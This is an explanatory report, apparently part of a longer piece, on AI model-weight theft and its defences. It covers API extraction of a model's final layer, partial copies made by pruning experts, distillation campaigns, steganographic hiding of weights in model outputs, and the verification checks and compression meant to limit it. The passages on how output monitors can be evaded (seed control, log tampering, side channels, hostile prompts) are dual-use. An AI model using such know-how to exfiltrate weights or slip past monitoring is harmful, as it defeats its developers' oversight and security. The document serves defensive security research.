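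The message survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong afterward, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The theft described in the same paper would be a much harsher test, since the repair alone takes up to 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and they report no trial in which they compressed a watermarked layer with their own method. They describe watermarks as effective and cheap, but only the second claim is well supported.

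Later work makes it plausible, but not certain, that a watermark would survive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) presents another mark stored in the weights. It was still readable after either of two quantization methods reduced the weights to 2 bits, or a third reduced them to 3. The tests did not go down to 1 bit. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests a different kind of mark, which appears in the text a model writes. About 60 million tokens of fine-tuning weakened every such mark in the comparison, including the paper's own, which held up best.

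A watermark is also useful only if the owner can examine the stolen weights. That may well be possible if a thief publishes the model or sells copies, but not if an intelligence agency runs it on its own closed network.

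## Stealing part of a model

Besides compressing the weights by storing each one less precisely, a thief can take only some of them. Whether a partial copy is nearly worthless depends on which part of the model the thief has. People often assume that it is, and therefore that a theft has failed if the owner interrupts it. Brown and colleagues assumed this when they estimated a thief's odds.

### The final layer

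In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using only replies from the public interface. The final layer is a small part of each model, and the queries needed to recover it cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. OpenAI had given permission in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

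The final layer is exposed because of its shape. Before a model chooses its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of this list is called the model's width. The final layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by a matrix *W*:

scores = *W* × list

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a width of 8,192, so its scores can't vary freely. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens and the width were two. Each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane, whose position depends only on *W*. Anyone who saw a few of the points could work out the plane. The scores of a real model likewise fill only as many dimensions as its width. Counting those dimensions gives the width,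 and their directions give *W*, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

Carlini and colleagues first checked this on open models, whose widths they knew. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the number of dimensions grew with each new set of scores until it reached 2,048, the model's width, and then stopped.

Collecting more replies can't remove the unknown mixing, because a matching change in the earlier layers would cancel it and leave the model's output the same. In LLaMA-65B, the mixing would leave about 67 million numbers undetermined, a quarter of the 262 million in the final layer. The whole layer is only 0.4% of that model's parameters, and the share is smaller in larger models. A trillion-parameter model with the same width and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's, would have 819 million parameters in its final layer, less than 0.1%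 of its total.

Nobody can run a model from this layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The width may be more useful to a competitor because it hints at the model's total size. They found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the numbers. They did not extract the final layers of these models, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

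The attack used two features of the interface, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. Using both features made the attack ten times cheaper than using only one, so a provider can make it much more expensive by not allowing customers to combine them. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding noise to the scores or replacing the adjustments with a list of banned tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

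An egress cap would not have stopped the attack, since the model's replies were ordinary traffic to a paying customer. The model's other layers are protected because they are not simple matrix multiplications, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

### Leaving out layers

A thief inside the servers can choose which parts of the model to take, and research on making models cheaper to run suggests which parts they could leave out. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted entire layers. A language model has dozens of layers that process text in sequence, each adding a correction to a running result. The corrections tend to be small in the later layers, so the result changes little from one to the next. Gromov and colleagues found the block of layers that changed the result least, deleted that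 block and joined the layers on either side. They then briefly retrained the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

Llama-2-70B kept most of its MMLU score until 40% to 50% of its layers were removed, when the score dropped to the level of guessing. Other models failed sooner, at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% for Alibaba's early Qwen models. Retraining raised the multiple-choice scores only modestly, but it restored most of the models' lost ability to predict ordinary text.

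But deleting any number of layers made Llama-2-70B worse at school maths and common-sense reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suspected that the earlier layers hold most of a model's knowledge and that the later ones are needed for reasoning. The models they tested date from about 2023, before companies began to train heavily on long reasoning. A current model probably makes more use of its later layers, so a thief who left them out would lose more of what makes the model valuable.

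### Leaving out experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are a more natural place to divide it. In each layer, a small network called the router selects a few experts for each token and sets how much each one's output counts. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tested what happens when some of the experts are deleted and nothing is retrained. They ran sample text through the model and gave each expert a score:

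score = average of (router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so an expert that is rarely used but contributes a lot when it is used will score well. Lasby and colleagues started from a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, deleted the experts with the lowest scores, and compared the result with that of a cruder method, which deletes the experts that the router uses least often.

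| Test, score out of 100 | All experts | A quarter deleted | Half deleted | Half deleted, by frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 0 |
| Using software tools | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 21.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

Kimi K2 wrote code about as well with half its experts as with all of them. The small gains are probably noise, because the larger models had only one run each. The smaller copy was clearly worse at general knowledge and using tools, particularly over several turns of conversation, where its score fell from 35.5 to 16.4. The cruder method ruined the model.

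The coding result is partly due to the sample text, which for the large models included programming exercises and records of bug fixing. When Lasby and colleagues chose the experts to delete using only general web text, coding ability collapsed, and some of the smaller copies scored zero. Half a model is therefore specialised in whatever the sample covered.

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tried the same method on two models with about 30 billion parameters each. They used 2,000 examples of each of five tasks from everyday work at Hostinger, a web-hosting company. The table gives the share of its original quality that each model kept.

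| Model | Experts deleted | Three sorting and extraction tasks | Two writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 101.5% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Nemotron | 25% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron | 50% | 79.9% | 42.8% |

The writing figures for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, are noisy because the intact model scored only 12.8 out of 100 on one of the two tasks. Even so, Nemotron lost 30% or more with half the experts removed, much more than Kimi K2 lost on code. Kimi K2 has three times as many experts per layer, which may make each one matter less, but the tasks differ too much for a reliable comparison.

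Most of the damage was to the form of the answers. On marketing emails, 90% to 95% of each significant loss came from failures such as invalid code, layouts that broke on phones and text that ran on without stopping. A thief could probably repair some of this by fine-tuning, since that is when models learn to follow formats. Neither group retrained its models, so nobody has measured how much fine-tuning would recover. Merging the surplus experts into the remaining ones did worse than deleting them in 16 of Rasymas and Kvedaras's 20 comparisons.

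### What half a model is worth

These experiments contradict the assumption that a partial copy is nearly worthless, at least if the thief chooses which part to take. Suppose that nearly all the weights of the hypothetical model are in its experts and that the thief starts from a 4-bit copy of 500 GB, which would take 50 days to steal at 10 GB a day. Dropping a quarter of the experts reduces this to 375 GB and 38 days, and dropping half reduces it to 250 GB and 25 days.

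In Brown and colleagues' text-only case, needing only half of a 4-bit copy more than doubles a thief's chance of success, from 22% to 47%.

A thief who instead copies the files in whatever order the servers store them, and loses access halfway through, gets an arbitrary set of experts. The results for deletion by frequency of use suggest that such a model would barely work, and it might also lack entire layers. Brown and colleagues' assumption is reasonable in this case. But the owner usually can't tell whether a thief chose which experts to copy, so a security team that stops a theft halfway through should not assume that the stolen part is worthless.

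The defender also can't rely on the selection step to delay a thief for long. To score the experts, Lasby and colleagues ran at most about 200 million tokens through their largest models, a small fraction of what a busy service processes in a day.

Leaving out experts usually seems worse for a thief than storing all of them at lower precision. A 2-bit copy of the hypothetical model is also 250 GB. In the earlier tests, 2-bit storage lowered Kimi K2.6's scores by at most 4 points, while deleting half of Kimi K2's experts lowered its score on multiple-choice questions by 14 points. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large. Deletion makes more sense for a thief who wants only one ability, such as programming.

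A thief could both delete experts and lower precision. Half the experts at 1 bit per weight would be about 63 GB, which would take six days to send under the illustrative cap. It is unknown whether such a copy would work. Rasymas and Kvedaras cite a 2026 benchmark in which the effects of the two methods did not simply add up, so a defender shouldn't assume that six days is enough to steal a working copy, or rule it out.

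### A public model with a secret difference

Some companies build their model by fine-tuning one whose weights are public on their own data. Anyone can download the original, so a thief needs only the difference between the two sets of weights. The size of that difference depends on how the company fine-tuned the model.

Low-rank adapters are a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute. The original weights stay fixed, and the company trains two thin matrices for each large one. Their product has the same shape as the large matrix, and adding it to that matrix changes the model's behaviour. Gromov and colleagues used adapters to repair their shortened models, which let them run every experiment on a single GPU.

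Take a weight matrix of 8,192 by 2,048, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. With thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 2,048, the adapter holds

16 × (8,192 + 2,048) = 163,840 numbers

or about 1% as many. If a company adapted every matrix of a public trillion-parameter model in this proportion, its secret part would be about 10 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 20 GB. A thief could upload them in two days under a cap of 10 GB a day, compared with 200 days for the full file. If the security team needs a week to notice, the cap would have to be below 3 GB a day. The 16 is an illustrative choice. With 64 in its place, the adapter is four times larger and takes about eight days.

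The saving is less certain if the company adjusted all the weights directly, because the difference then has as many numbers as the model itself. Most of them are probably close to zero, so they should compress well, but the rounding errors have to be small compared with the changes, not just compared with the weights, or they would erase the fine-tuning. At 2 bits per number, the difference would be 250 GB, the same size as a 2-bit copy of the whole model.

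In the extreme case, the company trains only a new final layer on top of a public model. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attack that recovered such a layer through queries alone, so the thief would not need to break into the servers.

The leading closed developers train their own models, but a version of the problem can affect them too. If a thief already has one release and the next is the same model with some further training, the thief can use the old copy in place of a public original. An upload limit that would protect the first release for months might protect the update for much less time.

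### Training on a model's answers

A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection, but distilling someone else's model against the terms of use is disputed.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests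 over many providers and intermediaries to avoid detection, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Distillation requires far less data than stealing the weights. Ten billion tokens take up about 20 GB uncompressed, a hundredth of the hypothetical 2 TB file. Even the tight cap of 10 GB a day would allow that much out in two days, and the agencies describe campaigns that lasted many months. A lower cap would not help either, because the tokens are answers the provider has agreed to send, and a distiller needs no more of them than a heavy customer does.

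Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries typically fall well short of the model they imitate. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memo from April 2026 similarly found that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, but could sell similar ones for less, with the safety measures removed.

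It is harder to say how much the six companies gained. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and say that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for the main training of V4-Pro. But a model can learn far more per token from a strong model's answers than from ordinary web pages, as COMPACT found with its shrunken model.

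The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaigns targeted reasoning in particular, and they list extracting models' reasoning among the more advanced tactics. Keeping the reasoning on the servers, as Greenblatt proposed for other reasons, withholds the text a distiller would most want. Beyond that, a provider has to rely on checking who its customers are and how they use the model. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan to counter distillation would worry Chinese labs much.

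### Research secrets

The methods a company uses to train its models can be worth as much to a rival as the models themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone two years behind needs eight times as much computation for the same result. Researchers published many of these improvements, so a thief would gain only the unpublished ones, but those could still save a great deal of money and time.

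Such insights take up little data. A hundred pages of text at 3 KB a page take up 300 KB, which would leave the network in under three seconds at 10 GB a day. Insights may also leak without crossing the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and that it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. They identified 44 ways it could get out. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers.

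Someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them, so RAND's framework for protecting methods starts from the appropriate security level for the weights and adds measures on top. The main one is compartmentalisation, dividing up the information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels this can include isolated work areas and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with daily work more than securing weights does, because a company can keep a weight file in one place but its researchers have to talk to each other.

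## The 2025 study on checking model outputs for hidden data

Compression and partial copying speed up a theft by making the payload smaller. A defender can slow it down without changing the egress cap by reducing the share of outgoing traffic that a thief can use. Brown and colleagues had only assumed that this share was a tenth. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check for data hidden in a model's answers and calculated how much could still get past it. For one model with 30 billion parameters, it was less than 0.5% of the traffic.

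### The channel that has to stay open

A thief who controls the servers that run a model could send data out in several ways, and the owner can severely restrict most of them. Engineers' logins and system logs, for example, need little outgoing bandwidth. But the servers must also send answers to customers, so a cap below the volume of those answers would interrupt the service.

Rinberg and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 1 TB model and outgoing traffic of "1000Gb" a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, so copying the model would take eight days. The example works only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day, which would let a thief who used all of it copy the model in one day.

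If a thief replaced a model's answers with pieces of its weight file, the output would be gibberish and easy to spot. Steganography instead hides data inside output that looks ordinary. This is possible because most sentences can continue in more than one natural way. If "big" and "large" would fit equally well, the choice between them can carry one bit, and the answer still reads normally.

In 2024, Karvonen, one of the study's authors, had suggested a simpler check, a small-model filter that would flag outgoing text that was hard to predict, or high in perplexity. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If it wrongly flagged 100 MB of honest answers a day and the owner let that much flagged text through, a thief using only that allowance would need 20,000 days to send 2 TB.

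Commenters objected that a thief can hide data in natural-sounding text that the filter would pass. They also argued that if text is predictable enough to pass, the owner could compress it and lower the cap, which gives a hard limit on how much data can leave. Karvonen replied that an owner could both filter and compress the text, and that the filter would work best against an attacker who controlled only some of the machines. He knew that hiding more data makes text less natural, but had no figures for the trade-off.

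### Recomputing the answers

The 2025 check is stricter, because it tests whether each word is the one the model would have chosen. Once the model has scored every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one partly at random, using random numbers that are always the same for the same seed. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest sum. Here is a simplified case with three candidates:

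| Candidate | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| snow | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| wind | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The software picks "snow". A trusted server with the same model, question and seed gets almost exactly the same sums and also picks "snow". If the outgoing answer contained "rain", the server would flag it, because the gap of 0.6 between the two words' sums is too large for a rounding error. A perplexity filter would have passed "rain", because it was the model's most likely word before the software added the random numbers.

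In the proposed system, the server that communicates with customers logs every question, answer and seed, and the exact model version. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the logged answers, and the security team looks into any significant differences.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. The verification server reads the question and the finished answer in one pass, which gives it the scores at every position, and then repeats the random choice at each one. GPUs read text this way three to five times faster than they write it token by token. Reading the finished answer also keeps one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the server wrote its own version and chose "the cat sat on" where the original had "the cat sat beside", everything after that would differ too.

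The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, 460 randomly chosen messages will include at least one of them with 99% confidence, and 12,460 will include at least 100. These numbers don't depend on how many messages the service sends.

### Why honest machines disagree

Even without tampering, two machines sometimes choose different tokens from the same seed, so a difference on recomputation does not prove tampering. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

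GPUs add numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are processing at once, and the order affects rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert. These effects change the chosen token only when the top two sums are nearly tied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues found in a companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), that over 98% of tokens matched exactly and that the rest usually had only two or three alternatives.

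Rinberg and colleagues also sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95% of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from conditions in a busy service rather than from the model.

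A provider could try to eliminate the disagreement, which would leave a thief no room to hide data in the choice of words. According to *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, processing a fixed number of requests at a time makes the service much slower, and calculations that give the same result for any number of requests need new software and add permanent overhead. Even then, a provider that uses several types of GPU would get small differences between their results.

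### From disagreement to a limit

The check therefore has to accept a few alternatives at some positions, and a thief can use the choice between them to send data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most that any method of hiding could send:

hidden bits per token = average of log₂(number of tokens the check accepts at each position)

The thief can send no data at a position where the check accepts only one token, and one bit where it accepts two. If the check accepts one token at 98 of every 100 positions and two at the rest, the thief can send 2 bits per 100 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token. An unchecked token can carry about 17 bits, so the check in this example leaves the thief about 0.1% of that capacity.

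The limit assumes that the thief has an outside accomplice who decodes the answers, has an exact copy of the model's probabilities, and knows the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for an accomplice who doesn't know the seeds, but these require changes to how the servers generate random numbers. With their rough figure of two alternatives at 2% of positions, one of these limits is about 0.02 bits per token.

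The study's method decides whether to accept each token by estimating how likely an honest machine with ordinary rounding errors would have been to choose it, given the seed. This estimate sometimes fails badly. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens got the worst possible rating. The method therefore also checks whether the token is among the model's highest-scoring candidates, for example the top eight.

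| Result of the two tests | Label | Most a thief can send with it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, given the seed | Safe | log₂ of the number of likely tokens, usually 0 bits |
| Unlikely, but in the top eight | Suspicious | 3 bits |
| Unlikely, and outside the top eight | Dangerous | About 17 bits |

The middle category, suspicious tokens, is a weakness. They make up less than 0.5% of tokens in honest traffic, so they add little to the average. But a compromised server could send many more of them, so the calculated limit holds only if the owner also reacts when they become unusually common.

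### The measured share

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the output to hide data in. A theft would then take more than 200 times as long, so one that took two days would take more than a year.

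In the running example, 0.5% of 10 GB a day is 50 MB. At that rate, stealing the 125 GB copy of the hypothetical model, which has 1 bit per parameter, would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years. It would take 125 days if the thief could use a tenth of the channel, as Brown and colleagues assumed, and 12.5 days if the thief could use all of it. The 0.5% is a share of uncompressed text, so a provider that compresses its answers and lowers the cap should expect hidden data to take up a larger share of the compressed traffic.

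The results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts the text and the large model checks it. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would let a thief hide more data in the output.

Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models far larger than the ones in the study, and the architecture may matter more than the size. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, compared honest answers from four models and found that tokens failed to match three to four times as often in the two mixture-of-experts models as in the other two. They warn that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

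### False alarms

The paper's abstract and body give different false-positive rates, meaning the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. One is 10⁻², or one token in 100, and the other is 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. Nearly every honest 500-token answer would contain a flagged token at the higher rate, compared with about 5% at the lower rate. The lower rate is more plausible for a check that the authors consider practical.

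Even the lower rate is too high to raise an alarm at every flagged token. A service that sends out 5 billion tokens a day and checks them all would get 500,000 false flags daily. Rinberg and colleagues left it to the security team to decide how to combine the flags, because a thief could concentrate hidden data in one account or spread it over many.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues filled this gap in October 2026. One of them, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 study. The team first tried raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, but this flagged over 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seeds. Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and raises an alarm at 200. An answer increases the score if it differs from the recomputed version by more than honest machines' answers usually do, and lowers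 it slightly otherwise.

On honest traffic, the score isn't expected to grow, so by a theorem from probability theory, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. After allowing for errors in measuring what is normal, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while traffic stays similar to that used for calibration, so the owner has to recalibrate after changing the software or if customers start asking different kinds of questions.

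The new alarm caught every simulated theft by a thief without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never went off on honest traffic. Thieves who knew the seeds were harder to catch. For Qwen3-30B, the alarm missed all of them within 250 answers, even when they hid 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, 5 billion tokens a day would leak about 19 MB, and stealing the 125 GB copy would take 18 years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that this would still be enough to steal small secrets, such as a password.

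The thief may also have some control over the questions. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, tested six models and measured 146- to 254-fold slowdowns on ordinary traffic but only 60- to 118-fold slowdowns on hostile traffic. A cautious owner should therefore plan for a slowdown of about 60-fold, or a usable share of 1.7%. Under the illustrative cap, the 125 GB copy would still take 750 days, or about two years.

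Recomputing answers also helps providers commercially, because it finds faults in their own systems. A bug in Anthropic's service once stopped it for weeks from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Karvonen and colleagues found that recomputation could reliably detect within 300 tokens whether a provider had swapped in a 4-bit copy of a model.

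### What the owner has to trust

The check assumes that the thief has full control of the inference servers. It is only useful if some other parts of the system remain secure:

| Assumption | What a thief could do if it failed |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs the correct code | Make it approve altered answers |
| The log records every message exactly as it was sent | Send one answer and log another |
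| Nobody can predict which answers the server will check | Hide data only in the others |
| The thief cannot choose or influence the seeds | Hide data in the choice of seed, so that the recomputed answer matches |
| Every outgoing message answers an incoming one | Send messages that nobody asked for |
| There are no side channels, such as the timing of messages | Send data without changing a word |

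These conditions are hard to meet, because someone who has taken over the inference servers may well have reached the logging system too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server on separate infrastructure, possibly with almost no network connection, and using a copy of the code from before the break-in. The verification server also needs a copy of the weights, which makes it another target, but its traffic is much easier to cap because it only has to report whether an answer passed.

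The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its description of the attacker allows outside accomplices to choose the seeds for their own questions, but an appendix requires that they not be able to. Owners should follow the appendix, and the paper's recommended defences include not letting customers set seeds.

The study also excludes models trained to write out their own weights on request. The recomputed answer would contain the same data, so the check would pass it. Stealing a whole model this way seems unlikely, since the network would have to memorise a description of itself as large as itself. The exclusion is more relevant to small secrets that a model could have memorised. The check doesn't help against distillation either, because a distiller wants the model's normal answers.

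### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can react, as when each of 10,000 compromised servers sends out one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives people time to respond. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have replaced the stolen one before it finishes. An egress cap is meant to turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Monitoring and a good response, including checking the model's answers for hidden data, should then turn it into a slow one.

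Checking outputs doesn't replace the bandwidth cap. If the verification server examines a sample of answers after they have been sent, a thief who doesn't mind being caught can ignore the 0.5% limit and fill the whole channel with stolen data. Sending the 125 GB copy would take three hours under a cap of 1 TB a day. Under a cap of 10 GB a day it would take 12.5 days, and the flagged answers should alert the security team long before the copy was complete.

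The owner could close this gap by holding back every answer until it passes the check, and generating it again if it fails. Rinberg and colleagues list this as an option. It would delay the answers, and the owner would have to check all of them. If checking is three to five times faster than writing, checking them all would add at least a fifth to a third to the computation needed to write them.

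### A lower cap for each data centre

A cap of 1 TB a day may be higher than a large provider needs at each data centre, because it can divide its traffic among several, though growth in traffic can offset this. A commenter on *text compression can help secure model weights* estimated that Google produced about 7 TB of output text a day in July 2025, assuming that a tenth of its tokens were output. Divided among ten data centres, which is a guess, that would be 700 GB each. Allowing for growth since then, the commenter estimated that a large data centre in 2026 produces 1 to 10 TB a day. The true figure for outgoing text could be much lower, because the number of data centres is uncertain and the total includes reasoning that doesn't have to leave the data centre. Even so, it is hard to rule out that the busiest services need to send out 1 TB a day per site.

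This table gives the time to steal the 125 GB copy from a single site:

| Outgoing text per site | No check | Hostile questions, 1.7% usable | Ordinary questions, 0.5% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 12.5 days | 750 days | 2,500 days |
| 100 GB a day | 30 hours | 75 days | 250 days |
| 1 TB a day | 3 hours | 7.5 days | 25 days |

Separate caps and the check therefore work best together, although dividing the cap gains nothing against a thief who controls every site.

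The check limits hidden data to a fraction of the traffic, so a thief can take more as the service's traffic grows. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a related proposal in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They want to help countries verify agreements on AI by recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre, so that inspectors can later have the work recomputed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a similar system.

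Cankaya and colleagues estimated that about 0.1 hidden bits per token would remain after recomputation. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak 1 TB in under three days, but it would have to generate at least 27 trillion tokens a day. That is more than half of the input and output tokens that Google's whole API processes daily. Few sites are likely to generate nearly that many, but a 1-bit copy of the hypothetical model is only an eighth of a terabyte, so leaking it would take an eighth as many tokens.

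## The 2026 study on compressing a model's answers

Compressing a model's answers reduces outgoing traffic, so the owner can lower the cap and still serve the same customers. Checking answers for hidden data instead reduces the part of the traffic that a thief can use. In April 2026 Rinberg and colleagues published *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which tests three ways of compressing answers. Two of the five researchers, Carlini and Warr, work at Anthropic.

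### Arithmetic coding

As in Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, the sender and the receiver run the same small language model, and tokens to which it assigns high probability take few bits to send. Arithmetic coding starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1, and each token narrows the current range to a fraction equal to the token's probability. The sender then transmits a binary number that identifies the final range.

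Suppose a customer asks for the capital of France and the strong model answers "The capital is Paris". With made-up probabilities, the coding goes like this:

| Word | Probability | Range after the word | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 50% | 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 |
| capital | 90% | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.15 |
| is | 80% | 0.5 to 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Paris | 95% | 0.5 to 0.842 | 0.07 |

The four words take 1.55 bits in total. In practice the sender transmits two bits, 10, which stand for all the numbers from 0.5 to 0.75, a range that lies entirely inside the final one. The receiver uses its own copy of the small model to produce the same slices, and finds that the number falls in the slice for "The", then in the one for "capital", and so on. Uncompressed, the words would take about 68 bits. If the strong model had answered "Lyon", and the small model had given that word a probability of 0.1%, that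 word alone would have taken about 10 bits.

Rounding to whole bits adds at most two bits to a message on average, according to *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025). The compressed size of a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on how well the small model predicts the strong model's text.

### Adapting the small model to the topic

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the small model. They sorted real chatbot conversations into 50 topics and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each of ten of those topics. The sender and receiver would both hold all the adapters and load the one that suits the conversation.

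| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compression program | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B without an adapter | 0.18 |
| Adapter for a different topic | 0.13 |
| Adapter chosen automatically from the question | 0.10 |
| Adapter for the right topic | 0.09 |

The automatic choice of adapter was right only 55% of the time, but the errors did little harm because a wrong adapter still helps. Programming improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

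A share of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token. The 2024 experiment got below 1 bit, but on an easier test.

Adapters help more with chatbot text than with Wikipedia articles, probably because chatbots write in a few habitual styles. On Wikipedia, they only reduced the share from 0.176 to 0.148. Without adapters, the share is about 0.18 for both kinds of text. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but they compare chat with adapters to Wikipedia without them.

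In the running example, the 10 GB of text that fills the daily cap compresses to 0.9 GB at 1.4 bits per token, so the owner could lower the cap to 0.9 GB a day. Stealing the 125 GB copy would then take about 140 days instead of 12.5. A site that sends 1 TB of text a day could lower its cap to about 90 GB, and the same theft would take a day and a half instead of three hours.

A real cap needs room above these figures for busy periods and for text that compresses badly, such as long strings of random characters. When a commenter on *text compression can help secure model weights* raised the problem of peak demand, the post's author replied that a limit can allow short bursts and still cap the daily total.

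### Shorter answers

Most customers don't care about an answer's exact wording, so the strong model can rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before the small model encodes it. Rinberg and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 on 90 competition maths problems. Ordinary answers compressed to 7.3% of their original size, brief rewrites to 3.9%, and the smallest of ten rewrites to 3.4%.

Rewriting made the answers about four times shorter but only halved their compressed size. It mostly removes phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which already took almost no data to send because the small model predicts them easily.

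The 0.034 for rewritten maths answers and the 0.09 for chat are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of text. Maths answers compressed to 0.073 without rewriting or adapters, so the rewriting itself improved compression by about a factor of two. Using adapters on rewritten text might save more, but the study did not combine them.

The rewrites led to the right result about as often as the full answers, roughly 70% of the time. The researchers first hid the result so that a rewrite couldn't merely state it, and the model had to work it out again from its own short version. They did not measure whether a person could follow the shorter text. A student who wants an explanation would probably notice the difference.

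### Ten yes-or-no questions
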